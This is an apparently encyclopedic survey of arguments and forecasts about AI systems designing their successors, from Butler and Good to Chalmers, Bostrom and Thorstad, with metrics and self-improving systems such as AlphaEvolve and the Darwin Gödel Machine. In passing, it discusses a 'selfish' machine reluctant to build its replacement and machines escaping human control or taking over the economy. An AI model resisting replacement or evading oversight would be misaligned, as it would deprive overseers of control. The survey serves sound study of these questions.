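# The post-intelligent-design era: arguments and forecasts about machines that design their successors

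## What it means for machines to design their successors

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett titled the last chapter of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), his book on how minds evolved, "The Age of Post-Intelligent Design". He meant a time when people make things using search and learning processes, and get results they do not fully understand. The phrase also fits a stronger and older idea, that machines will one day design better machines, which will design better ones again, with no person taking part. Researchers mostly call this recursive self-improvement or the intelligence explosion. For decades it was a subject for theorists. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and those companies aim to automate the rest of the research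 as well.

### Design with and without understanding

Dennett's story starts with natural selection, which produces good designs without a designer. One of his favourite examples was the Australian cathedral termite. Colonies build mounds that regulate temperature and gases underground, yet no termite has a plan of the mound or any idea what it is for. Dennett calls this competence without comprehension. He writes in the book that there is "no architect termite", a line that appears in Tufts Now's *Why are there minds* (2017).

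Human beings came out of the same blind process but design differently. An engineer knows what a bridge is for, works out in advance whether it will stand, and corrects the drawing before anyone pours concrete. Dennett called the period in which people design this way the age of intelligent design (unrelated to the creationist doctrine of that name). People reached it through what he called cranes, which are products of earlier design that make further design easier. A calculator is one example. Tools that help to make better tools are therefore not new, so AI that helps to build AI has precedents.

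The "post" in Dennett's title refers to designers handing part of the work back to blind processes. In Big Think's *AI is evolving on its own. Does that make it dangerous?*, he quotes Orgel's Second Rule, "Evolution is cleverer than you are", and says that many AI engineers have accepted this and let learning systems do most of the work. The resulting systems are black boxes that very often give the right answer, though nobody understands in detail how. Poole (2017), in *How nature created consciousness*, a review of the book, gives the example of AlphaGo, a program built to learn the board game Go for itself, which beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015.

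People remain part of this process. The makers of AlphaGo chose the game, wrote the learning program and decided when the result was good enough, but they gave up a full understanding of the product. If machines designed their successors, people would give up those choices too. Either loss can occur without the other. People can run every step of a project and end up with a system they cannot explain, which is the normal situation in AI now. A machine could also, at least in principle, redesign a piece of software by reasoning that a human engineer could follow line by line. Dennett touched on the idea of machines designing their successors. He wrote that people have begun to make artefacts that design artefacts, and added in brackets that those might do the same in turn. He doubted that this was close, though, and *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?* (Maden, 2024) recounts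 that Dennett worried more about people trusting incompetent machines too soon.

### How companies build a large AI model

A large AI model is a neural network, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. People design the network's structure, the training procedure, the data and the tests, but they don't write the weights by hand. To make a successor, developers often revise these designs and train a new network from scratch, although they also make new versions by training an old one further.

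The work begins with ideas about what to change, such as a different structure, a better mix of data or a more efficient way of doing the same arithmetic. Engineers turn an idea into code, and researchers test it on small models because testing every idea at full size would cost far too much. They judge from the results whether the gain will hold at full scale. Changes that pass these tests go into the main training run, in which the network learns from an enormous amount of text and other data on many chips at once. Such a run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

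Post-training turns the raw model into something usable, partly by showing it examples of good answers. In mathematics and coding, much of post-training now consists of letting the model generate attempts and reinforcing those that pass an automatic check. Testers then evaluate the model's ability and safety, and their findings provide ideas for the next round.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), divide AI development into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, building infrastructure and supervising training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, people still have an advantage over AI in what researchers call taste or judgement: picking the problems that matter, knowing which results to trust, and seeing when an approach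 has failed. A system that designed its successor with no person involved would have to make these judgements itself.

The main inputs to AI research are people, computing power ("compute") and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects outsiders' estimates of these inputs. Researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. Of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, only about 10 per cent went on final training runs. The rest went on experiments, meaning training that helped researchers find out what to build but did not feed directly into a public product.

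A machine researcher would need chips both to run on and to test its ideas. Leading companies have published very little about how they divide their chips between these two uses. Training data used to be mainly text from the internet and demonstrations by human experts, but developers now add a good deal of material that models generate.

"Designing a successor" normally excludes making the chips and building the power stations. Chan and colleagues separate advances in software (data, algorithms, code and the way a company organises research) from advances in hardware, and concentrate on software because its feedback loop is much shorter. A company can use an improved model for research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories and construction. So "no person taking part" refers only to the design work, and a great many people may still make,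 finance and power the machines.

### Measuring progress

Claims that AI progress is speeding up depend on how progress is measured. Economic models of AI systems designing their successors mostly track algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues write as *A* and define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. In their example, the training compute needed to match the text-prediction score of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency grew by a factor of roughly two and a half each year.

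Better algorithms have much the same effect as more chips, so researchers often multiply the gains from each and call the result "effective compute". *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), multiplies three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for compute per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms. The product is a little over eleven, which the report rounds down to tenfold growth a year and describes as both conservative and very uncertain.

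Efficiency describes the resources needed to reach an ability, not what the newest model can do. For that, Cunningham and colleagues point to two common measures. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare two models that have no test in common. The units are arbitrary, so a ten-point gap is meaningful only in comparison with other gaps on the same scale.

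The evaluation group METR uses a more intuitive measure, the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task much sooner than a person would. Anthropic reports that its own models' horizons on software tasks rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The rise from an hour and a half to 12 hours is three doublings in twelve months. For the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because it was running out of long enough tasks.

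Both measures have flaws, and success on benchmarks does not always lead to faster work in practice. A more basic problem, described in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), is that existing evaluations measure parts of the feedback loop without showing how a gain in research ability changes the productivity of the AI development that follows. A longer time horizon is evidence of what a model can do, but rather weak evidence of how much sooner the next model will arrive.

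### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in several ways. Cunningham and colleagues found usage so inconsistent that they based their analysis on a different concept. In the loosest usage, RSI is any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every invention. Better computer chips, for instance, have long run better chip-design software.

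Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term in 2001, used it more narrowly. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he meant self-improvement that increases a system's ability to improve, rather than its performance at some task. A model that finds a better way to train models would count, but one that gets better at translating Turkish would not.

Anthropic sets the bar much higher, at a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and states that AI has not reached this point. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" very inclusively, for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and for both a system that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. Genewein and colleagues also include partial forms, such as AI creating or selecting training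 data for the next model, and think it plausible that this is already happening.

Much of the apparent disagreement about whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) has begun comes from different definitions of the term. People who give opposite answers may agree on every fact about what happens inside an AI company. The broad definition (AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then do the same) seems more useful, provided that people say each time how much of the work humans still do.

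The more realistic picture of machines designing their successors is a company where many AI agents write code and run experiments for a model that does not exist yet. A single program rewriting its own code is not required, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes. In one of the futures Anthropic sketches, AI does most of this work while people set the directions and judge the results. In another, AI systems build their successors, and people no longer design them but mostly oversee and check the work.

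### Automation, acceleration and explosion

Three thresholds get mixed up with RSI and with each other, and most of the arguments about the subject depend on keeping them apart.

Full automation of AI research means that AI systems can do every step of designing and building the next system without people. Cunningham and colleagues add that the machines' improvements must be at least as good as those human researchers would make for the same money. They also distinguish being able to automate something from doing it. A company might keep its researchers because regulators insist or because organisations change slowly.

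Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up even though human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. The rate of growth itself has to rise, so efficiency that triples every year is growing very fast but not accelerating. In reality, the inputs have been growing quickly too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at the leading companies are growing two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold. Rapid progress under those conditions does not by itself show that AI is driving it. By their own rough calculation, the feedback loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

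The British mathematician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965 for a rapid and repeated rise in machine ability once machines design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues define it strictly, as capabilities going to infinity in a finite time. Chan and colleagues use it more loosely, for years of advances squeezed into months or less. The strict version describes a mathematical singularity in a model, and using it doesn't require believing that anything real becomes infinite. Genewein and colleagues expect that frictions would slow growth long before that point in any finite system, and they note that people commonly use "singularity" even for growth that has no such point.

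Progress in AI can slow down even when machines design all of their successors. Suppose a company has automated all of its AI research and owns a fixed number of chips. Each time its AI researchers double algorithmic efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many of them. The first doubling takes a month. But ideas get harder to find, and each doubling takes three times as much research work as the one before. Because the number of researchers only doubles, each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the last. The second takes a month and a half, and the tenth takes more than three years.

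The outcome depends heavily on that one assumption. If each doubling needed exactly twice the work of the last, every doubling would take a month, which is growth at a constant rate. If each needed only one and a half times the work, it would take three-quarters as long as the one before, and any number of doublings would fit within four months. That is an explosion in the strict sense, with a singularity at month four. A real company would reach some other limit first, such as the time a training run takes.

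Acceleration does not have to end in a singularity. If successive doublings took 12, 6, 4 and 3 months and kept shrinking in that pattern, progress would speed up for ever. But the total time would grow without limit, so the curve would not reach infinity at any finite date.

Acceleration also does not require full automation. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* places the turning point where a gain in AI research ability raises future research productivity more than the growing difficulty of research lowers it. That point is not tied to a particular level of intelligence, so a company could in principle cross it while people still did part of the work, or automate all the work without crossing it. A company could also cross it only temporarily. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one component of training until little room for improvement remains.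 For example, low-level chip code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can at most double in efficiency. A large enough spurt might still compress years of progress into months before it ended, and so count as an explosion in the looser sense.

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design machines better than people can. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not, if ideas become harder to find or if the cycle of machines designing better machines runs short of something it needs.

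## The original argument and its critics

The idea that machines could produce better machines is older than the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. He applied the theory of evolution to levers, clocks and steam engines, and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". In his account, people acted as natural selection by keeping and refining the machines that served them best. Butler conceded that machines could not yet reproduce without human help, though they were already helping to make other machines.

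Butler took the idea further in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, recounts that he likened a complicated machine to "a city or society" and imagined whole groups of machines reproducing together, no longer assuming that a machine must copy itself alone. People still improved the machines, because they believed it was in their interest.

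The mathematician Alan Turing also expected people to fall behind, but his argument concerned machines that learn. In a 1951 talk for BBC radio, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI, includes the line.

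I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Turing, added the step in which the machine takes over the design work. Muehlhauser dates Good's first description of this idea to 1959. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but one with the potential of the baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning progress far faster than any before.

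### The argument in steps

Good's best-known statement of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The argument has three stated steps and two unstated ones:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be better at it than any person.
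3. It can therefore design a machine better than itself, since people designed it and it designs better than they do.
4. Unstated: each gain in ability brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design.
5. Unstated: the machines will have the motive and the means to keep designing.

Conclusion: there will be an intelligence explosion, and machines will leave human intelligence far behind.

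The argument needs premise 4, proportionality, to get from a series of better machines to an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent more able, that successor designs one that is 5 per cent more able, the next gain is 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine designs one better than itself, yet ability never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. If the gain instead stays at 10 per cent, ability passes a hundred times the starting level in the 49th generation.

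Good had noticed some of the weak points in 1962. He acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none. He also saw that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one to replace it. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

Good's forecasts were too early. He guessed 1978 in the 1962 essay, and in a passage from the 1965 paper quoted in Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, he thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He added that it would be the last invention people need make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The missed dates count against his confidence that people would soon build such a machine, but they aren't evidence about what would happen after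 someone built one.

### A more careful version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument in *The Singularity* so that critics could see exactly what they had to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so his timeline is much longer than those in most versions of the argument.

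He supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on whether people reach AI by what he calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer is not extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning does seem to be extendible, since developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Machine learning is the method that has since succeeded, so the second premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

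The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good assumes this without stating it, and Chalmers thinks it is perhaps the most promising place to resist the argument. Intelligence could have an upper limit. Returns could diminish, as in successive gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent. More intelligent systems might also not be better designers.

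He answers each worry briefly. He says it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to hit the upper limit. Against diminishing returns, he argues that small differences in design ability among humans seem to have very large effects, since Turing's abilities led to a computer while an average person's would have led to nothing important. He adds that machines may also run much faster than brains, and a large increase in speed could produce some of the effects of an explosion even if intelligence rose only a little. The thesis also has to hold for only one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

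Because some people doubt that "intelligence" names a single measurable thing, Chalmers gives a second version of the argument that doesn't rely on the concept. It requires one capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, so that a system with more of it can create systems with proportionately more still. An explosion in programming ability would be interesting only if other capacities, such as the ability to do science, rose with it, and Chalmers calls the extent of that link an open question. The second version suits AI companies better than Good's original does, because they can test how well a system writes code or runs experiments without settling what intelligence is.

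Every premise in Chalmers's argument is qualified with "absent defeaters". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a piece published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, took this to mean "absent anything that may get in the way", which would make the conclusion nearly empty. Chalmers defines a defeater more narrowly, as something that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because they would mean that the systems lacked the capacity. Good's selfish machine is a defeater, and Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is a defeater of this kind, in which people or machines choose not to continue. An effective worldwide ban would therefore prevent an explosion without refuting the argument.

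A journal later printed 26 responses to the article. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered them and expressed mild disappointment that none had focused on the proportionality thesis.

### Why the rise might be fast

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 1996, in an essay that Chalmers quotes, that an intelligence explosion would be fast. Computing speed was doubling every two years. Once machines did the design work, Yudkowsky reasoned, each doubling would take two years of their own working time, which would amount to less calendar time as they got faster. The first doubling would take two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the whole infinite series would be over in four years. Ray Solomonoff had made a similar argument in 1985. Yudkowsky later disowned the essay and stopped relying on hardware trends.

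Yudkowsky's later argument is about software. He asks how much a system gains by using its intelligence to improve its own thinking, and whether it can reinvest the gain. An AI that was better at computer science than its inventors might make large improvements using computers it already had or could rent, without waiting for a new chip factory. It could then use those improvements to find more. He finds some support in human evolution. The brains of human ancestors kept growing, which suggests to him that the benefits of extra brain size were rising, presumably because the wiring was improving too. This supports proportionality only indirectly, since evolution selects for survival and early humans weren't designing brains.

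Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), put the question of speed into a formula, which Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets out and criticises:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to produce one unit of improvement. The system improves quickly when optimisation power is high and recalcitrance is low.

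Bostrom's own example shows how quickly this can accelerate. Human effort stays constant and, alone, doubles the system's intelligence every 18 months. Bostrom assumes that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve, so recalcitrance is 1/*I*, where *I* is intelligence. Time is measured from the moment the system contributes as much design effort as the humans do. *I* is set to 1 at that moment, and the system's effort grows in proportion to *I*. Total effort is then proportional to 1 + *I*, and dividing it by recalcitrance gives a growth rate proportional to *I*(1 + *I*). The next doubling takes seven and a half months instead of 18. Intelligence has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and the curve reaches infinity at 18.

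The result depends on recalcitrance falling. If it stayed constant, the same machine effort would give exponential growth, which has no singularity. If it rose in proportion to intelligence, progress would be linear. The proportionality thesis covers only the machine's contribution to the effort, which is in the formula's numerator. A machine could become a proportionately better designer and its progress could still slow because the problem had become harder.

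Bostrom thought the rise would most likely be either "fast" (minutes, hours or days) or "moderate" (months or years).

### Many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, record that the two debated in person in June 2011 and that Hanson returned to the subject in 2014. "Foom" was their word for a very sudden rise in machine intelligence.

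Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes his view, many people invent and improve technologies over decades or centuries, and each technology makes others possible, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. No single inventor gets far ahead of the others, because everyone borrows from everyone else.

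The debate, which Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues published as a book, opens with Hanson's imaginary company UberTool. The company makes tools so good that it can use them to improve one another, and it plans to use the improved tools to take over the world economy. Hanson compared UberTool with the work of Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing who wanted his team to use its own tools to build better ones. Engelbart's tools were impressive and influential, but his laboratory did not pull far ahead of the rest of the industry.

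Hanson denied that proportionality holds for any single machine or project. He argued that the ability to design comes from a large stock of innovations, most of which other people made, so improving one designer improves the designs only a little. He did not deny that machines could surpass people or that the whole economy could speed up enormously, and one of his posts in the debate is titled "Emulations Go Foom".

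Yudkowsky replied that earlier tools did not change their users' brains. Engelbart's engineers had better screens and keyboards but were no smarter, whereas an AI that improved its own design would become a better designer.

The record since then favours Hanson on where progress comes from. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has attributed the advance from the company's GPT-3 model to GPT-4 to a great many small improvements. Progress has also come from big ideas, notably the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and from a huge increase in computing power. But a need for many small innovations doesn't prevent a feedback loop if AI systems can produce them in large numbers. Good's argument therefore survives this objection when applied to a large company or the AI industry as a whole. It is much weaker for a lone program in somebody's basement, which would have to replace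 the work of thousands of people before it could overtake the rest of the world.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects that intelligence depends not only on a brain but also on a body, a language, an education, tools and a supply of problems worth solving. A much better brain in the same surroundings would soon be limited by them. He adds that existing systems that improve themselves do not explode, and his main example is science. It produces instruments and methods that make further science easier, and it has had more and more people and money, yet it advances at a fairly steady pace.

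Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, place Chollet among the critics who expect basic constraints or diminishing returns to prevent machines from rapidly advancing beyond human control. Like Hanson, he denies that a machine gets better at design in proportion to gains in its own ability, because those gains are only part of what it needs to design better.

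The point about surroundings is correct, but it may matter less for AI research than for most work. An AI researcher's surroundings are largely code, data, test results and chips. AI systems can improve all of these except the chips from inside a data centre, and Chalmers's argument requires only one capacity that amplifies itself. Determining how far the supply of chips limits the process requires quantitative evidence rather than general reflections on the nature of intelligence.

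The comparison with science is more troubling because it rests on a real track record. The best reply is that the loop in science has always run through human beings. Better science gives scientists better microscopes, but it does not give them better brains or quickly produce a million more of them. AI research might do both. This makes science an imperfect guide, but machines would also run out of easy discoveries, and nobody has yet watched a loop without humans for long enough to know which effect is stronger.

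Salvaggio (2026) makes a newer form of the objection in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. He compares a closed loop of AI systems to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. The agents are copies with the same training, so they tend to settle on the same ideas. Much of their recent progress has come on automatically checked tasks such as coding, and he sees no reason to assume that other abilities will follow. On this view, a capacity can amplify itself without producing the other abilities needed to design a successor.

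A loop of AI research is not fully closed, however. When an agent trains a small model and measures the result, it gets information that no model made up. The experiment can show that an idea failed, but not which idea was worth testing, and Salvaggio's case is stronger on this point. He accepts that automating a supply of varied ideas is not impossible. The argument holds here as well, but only if research judgement improves along with coding, which people can test.

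Researchers disagree about explosive growth. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 and found those in universities more sceptical than those at the leading AI companies. Company researchers see results that outsiders do not, and they have more reason to believe in the product. Because only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, the interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the numbers on each side.

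### The evidence for sustained growth

The philosopher Thorstad makes the most thorough attack on the proportionality thesis. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he disputes that their intelligence would then grow fast enough for long enough to produce an explosion. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, so an explosion on Bostrom's timetable would require faster than ordinary exponential growth.

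He has five reasons for doubt. Extraordinary claims need strong evidence. Good ideas get harder to find, as economists have documented in several industries. A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm become instantaneous and the rest stay as they are, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Physical limits eventually stop any growth, and transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom. Finally, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-millionfold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

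Thorstad also offers population growth as a cautionary example. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known model published in 1960 projected that it would reach infinity by 2026. Birth rates fell instead, and the United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. The 1960 model had fitted past data well, but that was no evidence that the growth would last.

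He then examines the evidence for the other side and finds very little. Chalmers supports proportionality mainly by comparing Turing with an average person. This is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. It also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. And Turing's machines could not design anything, so the example covers only one round of the loop.

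Thorstad also finds Bostrom's argument inadequate. Bostrom suggests that developers could speed up an emulated brain, feed a system the Library of Congress or give it more hardware. Thorstad agrees that such things would help, but sees no reason to think they would help enough. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be sufficient, but gives no support for this. He cites Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as evidence of falling recalcitrance, as if the effort behind it had been roughly constant. In fact, the research effort needed to sustain the doublings rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so recalcitrance was rising.

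These criticisms seriously weaken the case for an explosion, but the five reasons are not equally strong. A bottleneck that limits a speed-up to tenfold would still let a company do ten years of research in one. Physical limits matter only if they are close, and Chalmers sees no sign that human brains are near them. An explosion is also possible with diminishing returns if ideas get harder to find slowly enough, as in the standard economic model that Toby Ord examines in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

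Ord also replies to the population example. A model of explosive growth could hold only briefly and still describe a very large rise in ability before growth reached some limit. World population more than doubled between 1900 and 1975, even though the prediction for 2026 was absurd.

The claim that intelligence lags behind computing power depends heavily on the choice of scale. Thorstad cites research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above, about a hundred times as much. Linear gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the ratio of scores. Chalmers anticipated this difficulty in 2010, when he noted that the argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence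 and fail on a rescaled version of it.

Thorstad invited his opponents to produce a measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and METR's time horizon now appears to be one. This weakens his claim that no such measure exists, but it gives little support to proportionality, since much of the rise in the horizon may be due to AI companies adding staff and chips.

Thorstad shows that Chalmers and Bostrom did not establish their growth premises and that Good's word "unquestionably" is unjustified, but he does not show that the premises are false. A burden of proof can justify assigning a low probability to an intelligence explosion, but measurements of how much progress research effort produces could raise or lower that probability considerably.

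### Possible in principle

Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, compared the singularity to an urban legend, saying it had some scientific plausibility ("in principle") and a punch line that makes people shudder. He accepted that machines might in theory overtake people, but thought this would be far harder than enthusiasts claimed. He challenged the premise that people will build an ultraintelligent machine, or at least that they will do so soon enough to be worth planning for. He did not challenge the reasoning about what such a machine would do next.

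The AI systems Dennett knew in 2015 gained their power from processing huge amounts of data, and he thought they understood none of it. But a lack of understanding would not stop machines from overtaking people. Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so a system that designs excellent successors counts as intelligent whether or not it understands anything. Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" fits such a machine well. He also wrote that no area of human work was clearly off-limits to these tools, and that science done by hand might one day be a niche pursuit like artisanal pottery.

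Dennett's objection therefore undermines only the dates in Good's argument. The difficulty Dennett had in mind looks smaller now that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that make them. His worry about misplaced trust in "clueless machines" applies to AI research as much as to anything else. If a company let systems that were good at coding but poor at noticing their own mistakes design its next model, its research could become faster but worse.

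### Collective intelligence

James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued in *Science* in 2026 that intelligence is collective, belonging to groups and the ways their members work together. They therefore consider it a mistake to picture one enormous mind improving itself. They expect a future rise in intelligence to come from large numbers of AI agents and people, organised rather like a city.

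This is close to Butler's society of machines, and it counts against Good's definition more than his conclusion. If no individual person designs a modern AI model, a machine has to outdo a company, not just "any man however clever", to take over the job. That is harder, so the step from a very able machine to a better successor is less automatic than Good supposed.

But a group can also improve itself. Good expected his machines to communicate so closely that it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one or several. Ten thousand AI agents that divide up the work, check one another's results and build a better generation of agents would fit the argument as well as a single machine, provided each generation also became proportionately better at organising itself.

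Human involvement makes the larger difference. If people in the group must choose the problems or approve the results, faster agents will spend more of their time waiting, and the group's speed will depend on the remaining human steps.

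## Which parts of AI research machines can already do

A round of AI research has roughly five steps: choosing a problem, proposing an idea, writing the code, running the experiment and judging the result. Machines are now very good at writing code and running experiments towards a goal that a person has set. They can also propose ideas that work, at least when a computer can score the outcome. The evidence that they can choose problems or judge untested ideas is much weaker.

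People still supervise most of this work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was "leading" 26 per cent of its model research and development. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) explains that "leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people monitor it.

### Proving that a change helps

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a self-improving program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

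The program starts with two parts, one that works on whatever task people have set and one that searches for proofs. The proof searcher's axioms, the statements it takes as given, describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever the designers know about its surroundings, and a utility function. This function is a formula that scores success and accounts for the computing time used. The searcher generates possible rewrites of the code together with candidate proofs. The program switches to the new code once the searcher has proved that switching now gives higher utility than leaving the old code in place. The rewrite can also replace the proof searcher.

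This rule takes later rewrites into account. A machine that keeps its old code can go on searching and may find a better rewrite, so it must prove that switching now is better than continuing to search. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the available resources.

The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. A Gödel machine must therefore pass over some changes that would help, even with unlimited computing power. A much bigger problem in practice is proving that a real change would help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool seems bound to help, but it might only confuse the underlying model, depending on how that model learned to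 work, and nobody knows how to derive the effect from axioms. The Gödel machine has remained a theoretical design, and even in theory people write its axioms and utility function.

### Trying changes and keeping what works

Newer systems test each change instead of requiring a proof. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that improves programs by something like natural selection. It keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to the same problem. Language models alter some of the better ones, an automatic evaluator runs and scores the results, and the scores help determine which programs the models are given next. A fast Gemini model suggests many changes, and a more powerful one suggests fewer but better ones.

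AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of Gemini's low-level code by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it is helping to improve the model it depends on, but only slightly. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a saving of 1 per cent is worth about three days of ordinary progress. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company was regularly using the system to help design its next AI chips. The system had also taken two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a small store of quickly accessible data, while comparable work had previously taken people months.

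People do much of the setup before AlphaEvolve starts work. The user typically supplies the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a study of the system's use in mathematics. The user also writes a description of the problem and a simple program to start from. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using the system spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it towards valid solutions.

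AlphaEvolve works on other programs, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues built, is a coding agent that rewrites part of itself. A coding agent consists of a language model and ordinary software that gives the model instructions, tools and a routine for completing a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites this software but does not change the model.

The system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines its own test logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even when it scores worse than its parent. Some low-scoring agents had high-scoring descendants, and the line that led to the best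 agent included two drops in score.

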